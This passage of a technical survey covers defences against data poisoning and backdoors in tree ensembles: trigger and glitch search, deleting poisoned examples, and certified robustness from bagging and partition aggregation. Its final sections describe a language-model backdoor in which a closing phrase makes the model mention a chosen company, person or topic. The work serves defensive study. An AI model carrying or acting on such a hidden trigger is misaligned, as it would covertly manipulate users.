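In another respect, the experiments make defence look too easy, because half of the inputs given to the extraction method carried the trigger. If triggers were as rare as in the earlier example, 100 in a million connections, only about 1 percent of the suspicious inputs would carry one, and the most frequent combination of changes could easily be something other than the trigger. The method also cannot show that a forest is safe to deploy, because there would be no triggered inputs to collect before the first attack.

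### Searching a forest without triggered inputs

Newer programs for analysing tree ensembles, though designed for other purposes, could help with such a check. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the smallest change to an input that gives it a chosen label, for instance to tell a rejected loan applicant what would have led to approval. A defender could run the search from many malicious connections with "benign" as the chosen label. If the same few values kept appearing in the results, they might be a trigger.

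For forests of 100 trees that average label shares, the median search time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets. An older method based on an SMT solver was much slower. The trees had at most five levels and the datasets at most 59 features, so these times are a poor guide to how long the search would take on MNIST. Small input changes can also flip the answers of ordinary forests, and only a test on backdoored forests could show whether triggers can be distinguished from those changes. Khouna and colleagues' method can also restrict the search to realistic inputs, but a defender should leave that option off because it could exclude triggers, which are unusual by design.

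Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for what they call glitches, narrow ranges in which a model's output changes and then changes back as one feature increases. White-box insertion produces this pattern. The edited Iris tree classifies a short-petalled flower as setosa at a petal width of 0.68 cm, versicolor at 0.70 cm and setosa again at 0.72 cm. Their program also sets the values of the other features, so it could find triggers that combine several features.

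Searching for glitches is NP-complete even for trees with four levels, but Chandra and colleagues could solve most cases in about an hour and a half for boosted ensembles of up to 1,000 trees. On one model, an integer programming solver took 0.78 seconds per feature on average, while the SMT solver Z3 took 1,149 seconds.

The drawback is that almost every model Chandra and colleagues examined had glitches. In a breast cancer model, for example, the predicted risk dropped sharply and recovered within a tiny range of one measurement. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. The researchers suspect that most glitches come from gaps in the training data. An inspector would have to judge each one, and a black-box backdoor that covers a broad range might not produce a narrow glitch.

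A defender who has one suspicious input could instead look for a majority explanation, a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the forest's answer in more than half of the trees. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) computes these explanations with a logic solver. The trigger of a perfect backdoor in a majority of trees meets this definition, but an input can have several majority explanations, and the solver may return a harmless one.

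### Repair by deleting training examples

A defender who can identify the poisoned examples can delete them from the model instead of pruning it. Lin and colleagues removed a backdoor from boosted trees this way, though a small trace may have remained. *DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) deletes examples from random forests exactly, so that the updated forest has the same probability distribution as one trained without them. Its main purpose is to comply with privacy laws that let people demand the removal of their data.

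The method places each training example in only a fixed share q of the trees, typically 10 or 20 percent. Deleting an example affects only those trees, and each has a smaller training set, so retraining them is about 1/q² times faster than retraining an ordinary forest, or 100 times faster when q is 10 percent. When a deletion changes the best split at a node, the program marks the node and rebuilds only the parts that later inputs reach. These techniques, combined with trees that choose their thresholds partly at random, made single deletions between 4,000 and 1.5 million times faster than full retraining.

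The owner has to train the forest this way from the start, so the method cannot repair an ordinary forest from a supplier. It also cannot remove leaves that a white-box attacker inserted by hand, because no training example produced them.

### What clean data the methods need

| Method | Clean data | Labels needed? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by leaf usage | Validation inputs without the trigger | Only to monitor accuracy | Write access to the trees |
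| Reduced error pruning | Validation examples without poison | Yes | Write access to the trees |
| Partial dependence plots | Typical inputs; a few triggered ones do little harm | No | Predictions, and an expert to judge the curves |
| Rule extraction | An untainted training set | No | The trees, and a supply of triggered inputs |
| Smallest-change search | Ordinary inputs to start from | No | The trees |
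| Glitch search | None | No | The trees, and someone to judge each glitch |
| Deleting examples | None | No | A list of the poisoned examples, and a model that supports deletion |

If a few triggered attacks get into the validation data, pruning by usage will keep the leaves they reach, even if their labels are correct. Reduced error pruning would benefit from correctly labelled attacks, because the backdoor misclassifies them, but false labels would make the backdoor look accurate.

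The port authority could therefore use its original dataset to prune a forest that the contractor had tampered with. But if another port had poisoned the shared feed, pruning with data from that feed would preserve the backdoor.

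## Training an ensemble that tolerates a bounded number of poisoned examples

An owner who suspects that the shared training set is poisoned and has no clean copy cannot use most of the defences described so far. The owner can still train the ensemble so that a small number of poisoned examples cannot affect enough votes to change its answer, provided the trainer is honest.

### Bagging as an early defence

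Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. Earlier work had shown that bagging can reduce the influence of outliers, especially if the sampling picks the most unusual examples less often. Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web attack detector, and their preliminary results looked promising.

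The poisoned examples in a backdoor attack all train the trees on the same pattern, so they do not behave like scattered outliers. Ordinary forests fail when 5 percent of the data is poisoned. Sampling unusual examples less often would help only if the poisoned ones looked unusual, and they often did not stand out in the malware experiments of Severi and colleagues.

Later defences limit how many members are trained on any one example. The owner can train each member on a much smaller bootstrap sample or on a disjoint part of the data.

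### How much poison a vote can absorb

Jia and colleagues proved that bagging tolerates a limited number of altered training examples, whatever the learning procedure. This number, called the certified poisoning size, varies by input because it depends on how clearly the ensemble's members agree.

Suppose the shared training set has n examples and each member learns from k of them, drawn at random with replacement. For a given input, let p₁ be the probability that a member votes for the winning label and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. If an attacker alters r examples, a sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k, and a member trained on such a sample votes as it would have done anyway. In the worst case, every other member switches from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch takes a vote from one label and gives it to the other, so it narrows the gap by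 two votes. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as:

1 − (1 − r/n)^k < (p₁ − p₂) / 2

Solving for the largest such r, and leaving out some tiny rounding terms, gives:

r* = ⌈n × (1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/k)) − 1⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For MNIST, with n = 60,000, samples of k = 100 and a gap of 0.9 between the two probabilities, up to 45 percent of the samples may contain altered images. The share is 44.9 percent with 357 altered images and just over 45 percent with 358, so the certified poisoning size is 357.

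Larger samples quickly reduce this number:

| Examples per sample | Certified at a gap of 0.9 | Certified for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,183 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 357 | 414 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 41 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 6 |
| 60,000 (an ordinary bootstrap sample) | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows an ordinary random forest. One altered example appears in about 63 percent of its bootstrap samples, which is more than half, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against that one example. A unanimous vote can do so only if each sample is smaller than about 69 percent of the training set.

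These figures are for examples that the attacker modifies. With samples of 100 and a gap of 0.9, the same theorem certifies 386 additions or 1,365 deletions. Modifications do the most harm because each one removes a genuine example and adds a false one.

Jia and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger number of poisoned examples without assuming something about the learning procedure. Their theorem has to cover procedures so fragile that one altered example gives the attacker full control of an ensemble member.

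### Results with small samples

The main test on MNIST used 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on 100 images. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and whose labels are certified not to change if up to r training examples are poisoned. At r = 100 it was 91.1 percent, so the ensemble would still label at least 91.1 percent of the test images correctly no matter which 100 of the 60,000 training images an attacker altered, or how.

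This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because nobody can train a member on every possible sample. Jia and colleagues instead estimated the two probabilities from the 1,000 votes, and limited the chance of any incorrect certificate across the 10,000 test images to 0.1 percent. Allowing for this estimation error lowers the number of modified images that a unanimous vote of 1,000 members is certified to withstand from 414 to 393.

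In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) ran a similar test on MNIST images with simplified pixel values. Certified accuracy was 94.5 percent with no poison, 85.5 percent at 162 poisoned images and 61.5 percent at 318. It dropped to zero at about 0.66 percent of the training set, close to the ceiling of 393 images.

With 200,000 connections, samples of 2,000 and a gap of 0.9, the port authority could certify its predictions against only 59 altered connections. To certify them against 3,000, the same 1.5 percent share that was enough to poison the PDF classifier, it would have to train each member on at most 39 connections. Such small samples would make the members less accurate, which would probably narrow the gap.

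### Partition aggregation

In partition aggregation, each training example goes to exactly one member of the ensemble. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed the method at about the same time as the bagging theorem. A hash function, which always turns the same data into the same number, assigns each example to one of m parts. The owner trains one member on each part, and the members vote. A member can be any kind of model, even an entire random forest.

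The certified number of poisoned examples is half the vote margin, rounded down. Each poisoned example an attacker adds can switch at most one member from the winner to the runner-up. If 101 members split 70 to 31, the margin is 39 and the certified number is 19. At worst, the original label still wins 51 to 50 after 19 additions, but a twentieth could reverse the result. When the margin is even, the rule for breaking ties can reduce the certified number by one.

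A modified example counts as two changes because its new content may send it to a different part, removing it from one member's data and adding it to another's. If the attacker can only modify examples, the guarantee in this case covers nine modified examples.

This certificate involves no estimation, so unlike the bagging certificate, it is never wrong by chance. It also holds if the attacker knows the hash function, because the calculation assumes that every poisoned example lands where it does the most damage.

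Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 additions to the training set. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify, they certified at least half against nine additions. Certifying an image against more than 500 additions requires a margin of more than 1,000 votes, and so more than 1,000 members, each trained on fewer than 60 MNIST images on average.

### What partitioning costs in accuracy

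Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the cost on a much larger task, 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one member | Most additions that any prediction could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 2 |
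| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 8 |

The last column is half the number of members, since no margin can exceed a unanimous vote. Splitting the training data into sixteen parts lowers accuracy by about 34 percentage points and protects against at most eight poisoned photographs out of more than a million.

Choosing among 1,000 categories is unusually hard. When the correct category only had to be among the model's top 100 guesses, accuracy fell much less, from 97.0 percent with one network to 83.2 percent with 16. To save computation, the ensembles also used narrower networks than the single-network model, which may explain some of the loss.

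Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one member needs for acceptable accuracy. If the port authority found that a forest trained on 2,000 connections was accurate enough, it could split its data into about 100 parts. It can check this with little computation by training a few forests on small fractions of the data.

Training sixteen narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, but prediction for 50,000 images took two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

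### Better certificates from the same data

Samples do not have to be disjoint. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, observe that bagging can tolerate no more poisoned examples than the size of the smallest group of training examples that together appear in the samples of over half the members. Random sampling makes this group smaller than it needs to be, because some examples appear in many more samples than others.

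Hash bagging replaces the random draws with hash functions. Suppose an owner wants 200 members with about 600 examples each from a training set of 60,000. One hash function divides the data into 100 parts, and a second divides the same data into another 100. Each part trains one member, so every example reaches exactly two members. With random draws, an example would also reach two members on average, but the most frequently drawn example would probably reach about ten, and an attacker who knew which example that was would alter it.

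Chen and colleagues also calculate how many predictions an attacker can change at once. Certifying each input separately assumes the strongest attack on each one, but the attacker has to choose a single set of poisoned examples for all of them. Accounting for this gives a stronger guarantee for the whole test set, though the exact calculation is NP-hard. They therefore split the test set into groups and add up the results, which gives a guarantee that is weaker than the exact one but still valid.

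*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces finite aggregation, in which the members' training sets overlap in a planned way. For instance, the owner might divide the data into 200 small parts and train 200 members on two parts each. Each member still learns from a hundredth of the data, and a poisoned example reaches two members out of 200, the same share as with 100 members trained on disjoint sets. The attacker gains less than with disjoint sets, where he can always target members that currently vote for the winning class, because two members that share a part may not both vote for that class, and some of the attack is then wasted.

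Run-off Election, which Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues published in 2023, changes the vote instead. The members vote as usual, then all choose between the two leading labels in a second round. Members who first chose a different label can therefore contribute to the result, which often lets the owner certify the ensemble against more poisoned examples.

### Does the certificate cover triggered inputs?

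Researchers disagree about whether these guarantees apply to backdoors. Zhang and colleagues say bagging and partition aggregation "cannot defend against backdoor attacks" because the attacker also alters the test input. Wang and Feizi argue that such methods do protect against backdoors if the trigger would not work on a model trained without poison.

They are describing two different guarantees. Let D be the clean training set and D′ the poisoned one, and write F_D(x) for the label that an ensemble trained on D gives to input x. As before, T(x) is x with the trigger inserted. Within the certified number of poisoned examples, partition aggregation guarantees that:

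F_D′(T(x)) = F_D(T(x))

That is, poisoning does not change the label of the triggered input. Zhang and colleagues require something stronger:

F_D′(T(x)) = F_D(x)

Under this guarantee, poisoning and the trigger together do not change the label of the original input. The two guarantees are equivalent when an ensemble trained on clean data gives x and T(x) the same label.

A made-up example shows what this means for a malicious connection and 101 members trained on clean data:

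| Input | Votes for "attack" | Votes for "benign" | What the certificate guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 95 | 6 | "Attack", with up to 44 poisoned additions |
| Trigger with little natural effect | 90 | 11 | "Attack", with up to 39 |
| Trigger that resembles harmless traffic | 55 | 46 | "Attack", with up to 4 |
| Trigger that already fools most members | 40 | 61 | "Benign", with up to 10 |

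In the last row, the certified prediction is wrong. Strictly speaking, that attack is evasion and needs no backdoor. The third row is more worrying for an owner, because the trigger alone brings the ensemble close to a wrong prediction, and a handful of poisoned examples could then be enough to produce the error.

Published certified accuracies are measured on ordinary test inputs, so they correspond to the first row. They do not show how many triggered inputs an ensemble would classify correctly, and an owner who does not know the trigger cannot measure this in advance.

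The owner can also use the certificate to check a deployed ensemble that may already be poisoned. If the ensemble may have learned from up to 30 poisoned additions, and a new connection receives a certificate of 39, then an ensemble trained without those additions would have given the same label. Any connection whose label the poison has changed must therefore have a certificate below 30, and the port authority could send all connections below that threshold to an analyst. This resembles the divided-vote test of Huang and colleagues, but here the attacker cannot avoid detection by getting every member to vote for the attacker's label, as long as the number of poisoned additions stays within the assumed limit.

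### BagFlip

BagFlip provides the stronger guarantee for small triggers. Each member learns from a random sample of k examples, as in bagging, but BagFlip also randomly changes some feature values, and some labels if the attacker might change them. It adds the same kind of noise to each test input before the vote. The noise makes it harder for members to rely on any small pattern and lets the owner calculate how far a limited change to the training data and the input could shift the vote.

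The owner has to fix a limit s on the number of changes per example, counting a changed label as one change. Most published backdoor results are for s = 1, which allows a one-pixel trigger with a correct label. The stamp that Khan and Abusaqer used on MNIST changes nine pixels and the label, so it would require s = 10. The definition covers only modified training examples, so it does not apply directly to a contributor who adds new ones.

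On a task that separates the digits 0 and 1, BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 96.5 percent when the attacker could alter one pixel in 1.5 percent of the training images and in each test image. An earlier method certified nothing at that level. But on a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the best version had a certified accuracy of only 34.6 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ensembles of random forests on Contagio, a collection of malicious and harmless PDF files, and obtained useful certificates against one-feature triggers. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, a large collection of Windows programs, the certified amount of poison was almost zero.

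### Beyond the certified number

An ensemble may withstand more poison than it can certify, since one example is seldom enough to control a member. Wang and Feizi tested this with backdoors in the photographs. They put a black patch in the centre of some training images, changed their labels to one target category and later put the patch on every test image. The table shows attack success rates for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and for a single pixel:

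| Poisoned images | Large patch: one network | Large patch: 16 members | One pixel: one network | One pixel: 16 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (0.0025%) | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 (0.01%) | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 (0.1%) | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 (0.3%) | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Dividing the data leaves the proportion of poison in each part roughly unchanged, as bootstrap sampling does, but it reduces the number of poisoned images each member trains on. With 3,843 poisoned images split among 16 members, each gets about 240. That was too few to teach the members a one-pixel trigger reliably, but more than enough for the large patch. Members given only a few poisoned images tend to memorise them without learning to recognise the trigger on new ones, an effect Wang and Feizi call poisoning overfitting.

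Once each member has enough poisoned examples to learn the trigger, the vote no longer helps. With the large patch, poisoning 0.1 percent of the images was enough. Fully grown decision trees might need fewer poisoned examples because they fit their training data closely, but these tests did not include trees.

### Fewer parts when only the labels can change

EnsembleCert, the white-box certificate of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, covers attackers who can change only labels. For each member of the ensemble, it first computes how many labels an attacker would have to change in that member's part of the training data to switch its vote to each of the other classes. It then finds the combination of vote switches that changes the ensemble's answer and requires the fewest label changes.

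For example, suppose five members split four to one. The standard certificate covers only one label change, because it assumes that two changes could switch two members and reverse the result. If switching any member takes at least 20 label changes, the attacker needs at least 40, so EnsembleCert can certify 39.

This favours larger parts, in which each label matters less. On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image was certified against 219 label changes with an ensemble of 10 members and 173 with 1,000 members. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200. In further tests, a single model trained on all the data often had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

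These comparisons depend on the ensemble members themselves being robust. The main results are for neural networks that are so wide that a simpler mathematical model describes their behaviour exactly, and whose settings strongly limit how closely they fit the data. With weaker limits, using more parts could increase the certified number of poisoned examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested ordinary networks and a linear classifier, but not decision trees. Certificates exist for individual trees, so one could try to extend the method to forests.

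EnsembleCert does not cover the usual backdoor attack, in which the attacker inserts a trigger into the training examples. Its experiments use feature extractors trained on all the unlabelled images, on the assumption that those images are genuine. A dishonest analyst at the port authority who could only change labels might still create a backdoor by relabelling connections that happen to share a rare pattern. EnsembleCert would limit that attack, but the same caveat applies to triggers that already affect a cleanly trained model.

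### Votes between language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend partition aggregation from predicting labels to generating text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divide a language model's fine-tuning data into shards and train one copy of the model on each. The copies then generate text by voting on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

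Many tokens can be acceptable, so the standard certificate is often stricter than necessary. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful token. Suppose 19 members give nine votes to one harmless token, eight to another and two to the harmful one. An attacker can change the output from one harmless token to the other by switching one member's vote, but has to switch five, taking votes from both harmless tokens, to make the harmful token win.

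In one test, each of the 500 ensemble members learned from 100 examples of how to call external software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the ensemble choose a particular wrong tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 members one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3 seconds.

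In another test with 20 members and the model Gemma2-2B, the share of prompts whose first token was certified against nine changes rose from 9.6 to 42.4 percent with run-off voting.

The same paper also tests an actual backdoor. The attacker altered about 10 percent of the examples that teach a model which answers people prefer, so that the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. Attack success is the increase in how often this happened, compared with a model trained on clean data:

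| Model | Topic | One model | Vote of 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |

These results are surprisingly good for so much poison. A vote of 20 members can certify robustness to at most nine or ten changes, and ordinary random forests fail with half this share of poison. If the poison had been concentrated in a few shards, the other members could have outvoted those trained on them. But Ghitu and Wicker describe the poison only as a "global 10% subset" and do not report how many altered examples each shard received. A random division would have put about 10 percent in every shard, so every member could have learned the trigger.

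Another possible explanation is that the members learned less of everything, including the backdoor, because each received only 250 training steps, while the single model received 5,000. Members that did learn the backdoor might also have mentioned the topic at different points in their answers, so no single token won the vote. To separate these effects, someone could measure how often individual members follow the trigger, or train a single model on all the data for 250 steps.

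The experiment therefore does not show that 20 parts would protect a forest against 10 percent poison. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems their certificates leave open.

### Which attackers break the guarantee

None of the certificates requires clean data, because each is calculated from the ensemble the owner has. They do require the sampling, training and counting of votes to be carried out honestly. Chen and colleagues add that the sampling and training must be reproducible, because otherwise the ensemble's answers could change between runs even without an attack.

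| Attacker's access | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Shared training set | It holds up to the certified number of poisoned examples |
| Individual samples | Each altered sample can cost a vote, so an attacker who edits most of them exceeds any certified number |
| Learning procedure or random seeds | It no longer holds, because one change can affect every member |
| Finished members | Each edited member can cost a vote, as with altered samples |
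| Vote count | It no longer holds, because the members' votes may not decide the answer |

A partition certificate for a 101-member ensemble can cover at most 50 poisoned examples. It therefore never covers Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker, who poisons the samples of 51 trees, or a supplier who edits 51 finished trees.

If a contractor does the training, the owner can apply the port authority's retraining check to randomly chosen members. A contractor who had tampered with 51 of 101 members would escape a check of ten about once in 1,900 attempts. The owner has to choose the seeds and also decide how to divide the data.

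The owner also needs a reason to believe that the number of poisoned examples is small. The other ports supply the port authority with 20,000 connections, far more than any certificate in this section could cover. The authority could avoid this problem by dividing the data by source instead of by hash. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that divides data by collection time to limit attacks that start late or are brief.

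Suppose the shared feed comes from five ports that each contribute 4,000 connections. The authority could train one member on each port's data and another 45 on separate sets of 4,000 from its own 180,000 connections. Even if all five ports colluded and poisoned everything they sent, they would control only five of the 50 votes. They could reduce a vote margin by at most ten, so any prediction with a larger margin would stay the same. This arrangement would not limit a dishonest analyst, who could mislabel connections in every member's training data.
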